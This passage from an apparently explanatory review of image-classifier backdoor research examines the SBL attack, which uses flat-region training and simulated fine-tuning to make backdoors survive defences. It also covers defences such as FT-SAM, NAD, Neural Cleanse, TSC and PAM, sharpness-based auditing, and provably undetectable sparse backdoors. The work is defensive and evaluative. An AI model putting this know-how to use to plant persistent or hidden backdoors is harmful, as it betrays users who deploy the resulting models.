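Without a continual-learning method, Step 1 is just fine-tuning on clean images, which is also the user's defence. When both used a learning rate of 0.01, the attacker did four times as much of this training as the user, with 100 passes over 5,000 images compared with 50 passes over 2,500. Steps at this rate were also large enough to carry the weights out of whatever flat region they had reached in Step 0.

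EWC held the ASR at 82.09% even at 0.01, but clean accuracy after Step 1 was 85.32%, about seven points lower than after Step 0. A user who tests accuracy before accepting a model might well reject this one. If the user accepted and fine-tuned it, clean accuracy would recover to 89.43% and the ASR would fall only slightly, to 79.91%.

Enough clean training at a learning rate of 0.01 can evidently erase a backdoor from a network trained with SAM, though this lowers clean accuracy by about 2.5 points. But the user gets the model after a gentle Step 1, which seems to help the backdoor survive. In an appendix, Pham and colleagues extended the user's fine-tuning to 200 passes for BadNets models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and the ASR stayed at 100%. On CIFAR-10, 200 passes over 2,500 images is as much training as the Step 1 run that erased the backdoor. They do not give the learning rate for these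 longer runs. If it was 0.01, gentle clean training had made the network resistant to harsher clean training later, and a defender would need larger steps rather than more steps. The ASR on ImageNet-10 dropped when the learning rate doubled, which also suggests that a defender needs larger steps.

The learning-rate test also conflicts with the evidence on SAM. In that test, a SAM-trained network kept an ASR of 100% through all of Step 1 at a learning rate of 0.005. The CBL model with SAM fell to 28.6% after a quarter as much clean training at the same rate, although both networks came from SAM training on largely the same data. Before any defence, the CBL model also had a clean accuracy of 90.20% and an ASR of 100%, exactly the figures given elsewhere for Step 0 *without* SAM, whereas Step 0 with SAM reached over 92% clean accuracy. This could be coincidence, but the result for CBL with SAM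 is the only evidence of what SAM does by itself, and someone should rerun it before relying on it.

### Less poison, other networks, pruning

SBL also worked with BadNets when only 1% of the data was poisoned. Its ASR stayed at 99.8% or higher under all three defences on CIFAR-10 and at 100% on GTSRB. At the same poisoning rate, the conventional CIFAR-10 backdoor started with an ASR of only 75.11%, and fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 reduced it to 2.98%. However, Min and colleagues had found that a conventional BadNets backdoor at 1% poisoning survived plain fine-tuning almost untouched. This disagreement is a reason not to read much into any single configuration.

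On VGG-16, an older and plainer design than ResNet-18, SBL kept at least 99.9% of its ASR on both datasets. It was a little weaker on ResNet-20, a lightweight network, where the SIG backdoor on CIFAR-10 fell to between 88% and 91%.

In the pruning test, Pham and colleagues removed filters one at a time from the last layers of BadNets models. They found that SBL models generally kept the backdoor better than conventional ones, and suggest that SAM makes a network less sensitive to changes in its parameters. They present these results only as curves, and they did not combine pruning with fine-tuning. For other types of defence, they argue only that SBL should not make the underlying attack less effective.

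### How strong were the defences?

The SBL experiments used no learning rate above 0.01 for any defence, and they ran two of the three defences in a milder form than their inventors had. Zhu and colleagues ran FT-SAM on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.01, which is twice as many passes and twice the rate used in the SBL experiments. They set the radius to 2, compared with 0.05 in the SBL experiments. The two radii are not directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues scale the displacement by the size of each weight and Pham and colleagues do not say whether they did the same. Zhu and colleagues report that a smaller radius may leave part of a backdoor in place, especially with complex attacks, although results were similar over a wide range of radii.

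The results for conventional backdoors suggest that the difference mattered. In the SBL paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the Blended backdoor still had an attack success rate of 33.13% after FT-SAM, while Zhu and colleagues got it down to 4.91% on a similar network. The SBL paper also reports that a conventional Blended backdoor kept a success rate of 85.86% after FT-SAM on GTSRB with ResNet-20. Since FT-SAM failed to remove ordinary backdoors in these experiments, surviving it is weak evidence that SBL's backdoors are resilient.

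With NAD the gap is narrower. Li and colleagues started at a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten after every two passes, for ten passes. Multiplying each rate by its number of passes gives a total of 0.22, against 0.20 for the constant schedule in the SBL experiments. The overall amount of training was therefore similar, but only the original schedule takes large early steps, which might move a model out of a flat region. Li and colleagues also found that NAD depends heavily on the amount of clean data. Averaged over six conventional attacks, it left an ASR of 35.93% with 1% of the training set and nearly 0% with 20%. Pham and colleagues tested it only with 5%.

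The 100% result is against moderate fine-tuning, with settings that the attack's designers chose. This doesn't show that stronger fine-tuning would have removed an SBL backdoor.

### Single runs, small images and an attacker in full control

Every result is a single figure without an error bar. ImageNet-10 has roughly 2,340 triggered test images, so the choice of images adds an uncertainty of only about two points either way to the 46.79%. Variation between training runs could be much larger. After FT-SAM on ImageNet-10, the conventional BadNets model had a clean accuracy of 37.08% and the Blended one 66.08%, although both had started at about 89%. Either the difference in triggers or chance variation in training might explain this 29-point gap. Repeated runs are unlikely to overturn the main CIFAR-10 result, an increase from 2% to 100%, but they could easily change the ranking of the continual-learning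 methods. The tests of SBL's individual components are also limited because they all used BadNets, the simplest trigger.

SBL's datasets are typical of the field. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits, while only about 20% used the full thousand-class ImageNet. In their own experiments, NAD was the best defence overall on CIFAR-100 but severely damaged clean accuracy on the full ImageNet. It is hard to guess whether larger images would favour the attacker or the defender. SBL's backdoors were weaker on ImageNet-10 than on the smaller images, but the defences also damaged the model's accuracy much more there, which limits how aggressively a user can fine-tune.

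Pham and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the attacker must fully control training, and they leave attackers who can only tamper with a dataset to future work. They advise users to take models only from reputable providers or to be involved in the training. In their conference slides, they also propose a benign use for SBL, which is to give models watermarks that nobody can remove.

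## What does this mean for removing backdoors and checking that they are gone?

SBL's results on CIFAR-10 show that a model can have good accuracy on clean images after fine-tuning and still contain a backdoor. The ASR would show whether the backdoor is gone, but measuring it requires the trigger, which the user doesn't have. Researchers can measure it because they plant the backdoors themselves. A user therefore has to choose a defence based on other people's tests, and how useful those tests are depends on which attacks they included.

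### What the usual tests leave out

BackdoorBench is a shared codebase for testing defences against attacks, with a public leaderboard of the results. Its code page listed 16 attacks in November 2025. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) count 20 attacks and 32 defences, and report 11,492 evaluations. SBL is not on either list of attacks or in BackdoorBench's documentation, *packages of attack and defense*, so a high rank on the leaderboard is not evidence that a defence can remove an SBL backdoor.

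This gap is typical of the field. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers and found that the vast majority tested only older attacks that mislabel the poisoned images, mostly with simple visible patches as triggers. Almost none tested an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. SBL's attacker is adaptive in this sense, because Step 1 simulates the user's fine-tuning. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on 16 defences, but SBL was not among the five attacks they used.

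### Defences that use more than clean images

Pham and colleagues tested three defences, all of which train on unaltered clean images. BackdoorBench also includes defences that work differently, and flatness should protect a backdoor from some of these better than from others.

Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean images to that class. If one class needs an unusually small pattern, it is probably the attacker's target, and the defence trains the model to give images with that pattern their correct labels. The search can still find a small trigger when the model's weights are in a flat region, because it changes the images and not the weights. Unlike training on clean images alone, this retraining also produces large gradients that oppose the backdoor.

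I-BAU and SAU use adversarial unlearning. They search for small changes to clean images that make the model misclassify them, then train it to classify the changed images correctly. SBL leaves little for the model to learn from clean images, but the changed ones can still produce large gradients. Flatness might help the attacker somewhat, because the weights would have to move further before the backdoor stopped working.

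Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) perturbs the network's neurons and removes the most sensitive ones. Flatness should make these neurons harder to identify, since SAM trains a network to tolerate perturbed weights. The neural polarizer (NPD) leaves the existing weights unchanged and adds neurons that counteract those responsible for the backdoor. Flatness should therefore matter little to NPD, but neither Pham and colleagues nor the later study described next tested it on SBL.

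### An independent test of SBL

In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested SBL against seven existing defences and a new one of their own, using mainly BackdoorBench's code. They used the EWC version with two triggers, a white square (BadNets) and Blended, and gave the defender 5% of the clean training data. The table gives the ASR (%) for six of the existing defences on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the images poisoned. Each cell lists the conventional backdoor first and SBL second.

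| Defence | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.74 / 93.48 | 99.61 / 97.67 |
| Fine-pruning | 1.17 / 1.13 | 49.47 / 79.74 |
| FT-SAM | 3.50 / 60.03 | 29.59 / 77.90 |
| ANP | 0.02 / 51.63 | 18.76 / 20.48 |
| I-BAU | 0.92 / 27.06 | 34.86 / 57.41 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.01 / 0.59 | 99.61 / 97.67 |
| SAU | 1.74 / 0.60 | 7.74 / 11.53 |

SBL's resistance to FT-SAM does not depend entirely on the mild settings used in the original experiments. For the FT-SAM row, Peng and colleagues ran the defence for 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.01, as its inventors had, though with a smaller radius. Across poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the SBL backdoors still kept an ASR of 60% to 89% with the square and 74% to 83% with Blended.

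Neural Cleanse's success depended more on the trigger than on how the model was trained. It removed the square-trigger backdoor from SBL models at every poisoning rate, but missed the Blended backdoor in SBL models and, at this rate, in the conventional model too. Neural Cleanse doesn't change a model when it finds no suspicious pattern, so those Blended figures match the ones without a defence. SAU did best of the six defences. On CIFAR-10, its highest ASR for an SBL model was 16.31%. But it left an ASR of 39.29% in one SBL model on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and it can sharply reduce clean accuracy, which fell from 93.14% to 65.38% in one conventional CIFAR-10 model.

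Some results vary with the poisoning rate in ways that are hard to explain. Fine-pruning left SBL's BadNets backdoor with an ASR of 91.07% at 10% poisoning, 1.13% at 5% and 31.77% at 1%. Peng and colleagues set the pruning rate at only 1%, so their fine-pruning was close to plain fine-tuning. ANP worked poorly at the two lower poisoning rates, as expected from the flatness argument, but removed the backdoor completely at 10%. These differences may be due to large variation between single runs of SBL.

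These models may also be weaker than the original SBL. Peng and colleagues describe building them with EWC but don't mention SAM. On ImageNet100, the SBL models started with a clean accuracy of about 72.5%, compared with about 84% for most conventional models. SBL is supposed to leave the user's training almost nothing to correct, but FT-SAM raised the SBL models to about 84% as well. On GTSRB, the SBL models also started about nine points below the conventional ones, and FT-SAM removed the backdoor almost completely, whereas it had no effect in the original experiments. The GTSRB results for I-BAU and SAU against SBL are identical to two decimal places at all three poisoning rates, which looks like a copying error.

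### Leaving the flat region

Peng and colleagues' defence, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), moves a model's weights much further than fine-tuning usually does. It uses a symmetry of neural networks. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, reorders the weights but doesn't change the network's outputs.

Two networks can behave identically while a network with weights halfway between theirs behaves differently. For example, a network with one positive input $x$ and two hidden neurons might have incoming weights of 3 and 1 and outgoing weights of 2 and 5. Its output is then $(3\times 2 + 1\times 5)x = 11x$. Swapping the neurons gives incoming weights of 1 and 3, outgoing weights of 5 and 2, and the same output. Halfway between these two networks, the incoming weights are both 2 and the outgoing weights are both 3.5, so the output is $14x$.

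TSC searches between two such copies for a network that has lost the backdoor:

1. Copy the suspect model and reorder the copy's neurons so that, in each layer, its activations on clean images differ as much as possible from the original's.
2. Train a curve between the two models on clean images, and take the model at $t=0.4$ on it.
3. Reorder that model's neurons to match the original as closely as possible. Train a second curve from the original to the reordered model, and again take the point at $t=0.4$.

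Each curve has the form

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_M + t^2\,\theta_B$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the fixed ends and $\theta_M$ is a set of weights that bends the curve. Each training step picks a random $t$, measures the loss of the network at that point and adjusts $\theta_M$. The first curve damages both the backdoor and the clean accuracy, and the second recovers most of the accuracy. The defender then fine-tunes briefly and repeats the whole procedure, for three rounds in total.

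This suggests why flatness might not protect the backdoor. A flat region limits how much the loss rises over a given distance, but TSC covers a large distance, where the local approximation behind that limit may no longer hold. Peng and colleagues prove that reordering the neurons raises an upper bound on the loss along the curve. A higher bound allows a higher loss but does not guarantee one, and the bound applies to clean images as well as triggered ones. The evidence that TSC harms the backdoor more than the clean accuracy is therefore experimental.

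TSC cut the ASR of every SBL model to below 9%. The tests covered both triggers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100, but only the square on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, the SBL models lost at most two points of clean accuracy. An older method, mode connectivity repair (MCR), also trains a curve on clean images, but the curve joins the suspect model to a fine-tuned version of itself, without reordering any neurons. After MCR, the SBL backdoors on CIFAR-10 still had an ASR of at least 71%.

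Some of TSC's advantage could come from extra training rather than from the symmetry. TSC trains six curves for 200 passes each, while MCR trains one curve and FT-SAM runs for 100 passes. TSC can also reduce accuracy on larger images, where one conventional Blended model fell from 84.90% to 75.88%.

Peng and colleagues also built an adaptive attack against TSC, in which the attacker trains a whole curve between the backdoored model and its reordered copy on poisoned data, so that the backdoor works all along it. TSC still reduced the ASR to below 10% for all eight attacks they modified this way, though SBL was not among them. They explain that the defender's curve takes a different route because it is trained only on clean images.

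### A low ASR may not last

Peng and colleagues measured the ASR right after the defence. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found that a low ASR at that point can be misleading. They took models that had been through one of five defences, including FT-SAM and their own FST, and retrained them for five passes on 1,000 images. A few of these images carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They numbered fewer than 1% of the images used to plant the backdoor, or fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 attack that poisoned 5% of the data.

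Retraining quickly brought the backdoors back, raising the average ASR by about 82 points in models defended with ANP and 85 in models defended with FST. The same retraining did not create a backdoor in models that had never had one, so the defended models must have kept some part of theirs. Min and colleagues also fine-tuned backdoored models on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. These models stayed clean after the retraining, with average ASR on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning rising only from 1.34% to 2.22%.

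They explain the difference with Pham and colleagues' straight-line test, which mixes the weights of the defended and backdoored models in varying proportions. For models treated with the ordinary defences, the ASR had generally risen above 20% when the mixture was half backdoored weights. For models trained on the real trigger, it stayed at 2% or less until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored weights. The ordinary defences had stopped soon after the ASR fell, while the model was still close to the backdoor.

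An attacker usually can't retrain a model that someone else has deployed. Min and colleagues therefore trained a small generator to alter triggered images so that the defended model would respond as its retrained version did. This raised the ASR by 66 points on average. Training the generator requires a retrained copy of the model, so their description of the attack as needing only queries applies only after the generator has been trained. Generators trained against one defence were less effective against others, with an average ASR of 32.1%.

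Their remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), computes each gradient after moving the current weights $W$ a distance $\rho$ back towards the original backdoored weights $W_0$:

$$W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|}$$

It then applies this gradient to $W$, as SAM does with the gradient from its own displaced point. The training data include images with a reconstructed trigger and correct labels. If the backdoor still works a short way back, those images produce a large loss, and training pushes the model further away. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the average ASR was 2.24% after PAM and rose only to 4.55% after retraining. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 1.56% and 7.48%, and PAM lowered clean accuracy by about five points. The CIFAR-10 tests used different values of $\rho$ for different attacks, but a user who doesn't know the attack can't choose $\rho$ that way. Min and colleagues suggest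 choosing it by watching clean accuracy.

They did not test SBL. If its backdoors really lie in a broad flat region, a defense might have to move the model's weights further before the backdoor stopped coming back. Peng and colleagues did not retrain their models after TSC, so it's unclear whether the SBL backdoors that TSC removed would return. Ordinary users cannot check this because they have no triggered images, but researchers who plant their own backdoors can.

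### Can an auditor measure sharpness?

If backdoored models usually lie in sharp regions, an auditor might find them by measuring sharpness, without knowing the trigger. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) argue in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* that a single measurement over the whole dataset is unreliable, because a model can sit in a small flat region next to a steep slope. Gradients from different images can also cancel out. If one image has a gradient of 5 and another −5, the average is zero and the model looks flat, although it is sharp for each image.

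Their alternative is directional sharpness. They run a few SAM updates on the model, each on a small random batch of training images. Before each update, they record the current loss $L_t$ and $s_t$, an estimate of how much a small change in the weights could raise that loss. The score is the standard deviation of $\log(s_t^2/L_t)$ over the steps. It should be low for a model in a broad flat region and high for one near a steep slope.

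The main backdoor test compared a clean CIFAR-10 network with one that had a BadNets backdoor, trained with 1% of the data poisoned. The two had nearly the same accuracy. The backdoored model's directional sharpness was about 16 times as high as the clean model's, while its ordinary sharpness was only 1.7 times as high. The test used a single pair of models, so it doesn't provide an error rate for a detector.

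Tan and colleagues also tested a sharpness-aware backdoor other than SBL, and their score remained the best of the signals they compared. SBL would probably be harder to catch, because its Step 0 uses SAM and the score measures how steadily a model behaves under SAM. In another experiment, an honest model trained with SAM scored 1.12 and one trained without it scored 5.71. The choice of optimizer alone can change the score fivefold, so an SBL model might look better than an honest model trained without SAM.

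The auditor also needs suitable data. The default settings use only ten batches of 16 images, but Tan and colleagues drew them from the clean training set, which someone who downloads a model rarely has. For providers who won't share their data, Tan and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the score is correct without revealing the images. The proof requires an independent guarantee that the dataset is authentic. An SBL attacker controls the training data and would also supply the proof.

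### Backdoors designed to evade detection

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect with any practical audit. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor in a trained model by adding a faint pattern to a few columns of weights in each fully connected layer and hiding it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing a model with this Sparse Backdoor from a harmless model with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

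If that belief is right, the proof should rule out sharpness scores as reliable detectors of this backdoor too. But the proof describes what happens as layers grow very large, so the experiments matter more for networks of ordinary size. Choudhary and colleagues tested three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on nine combinations of architecture and dataset. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12, where zero means guessing.

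Fine-tuning reduced the attack's success inconsistently across these combinations, and Choudhary and colleagues consider it an unreliable defence on its own. They conclude that researchers should develop methods that neutralise backdoors without having to find them first. They tested their own attack, not SBL, which has a different weakness. Neural Cleanse did find SBL's small square trigger, and once it had reconstructed the trigger and trained against it, the flat region gave the backdoor little protection.
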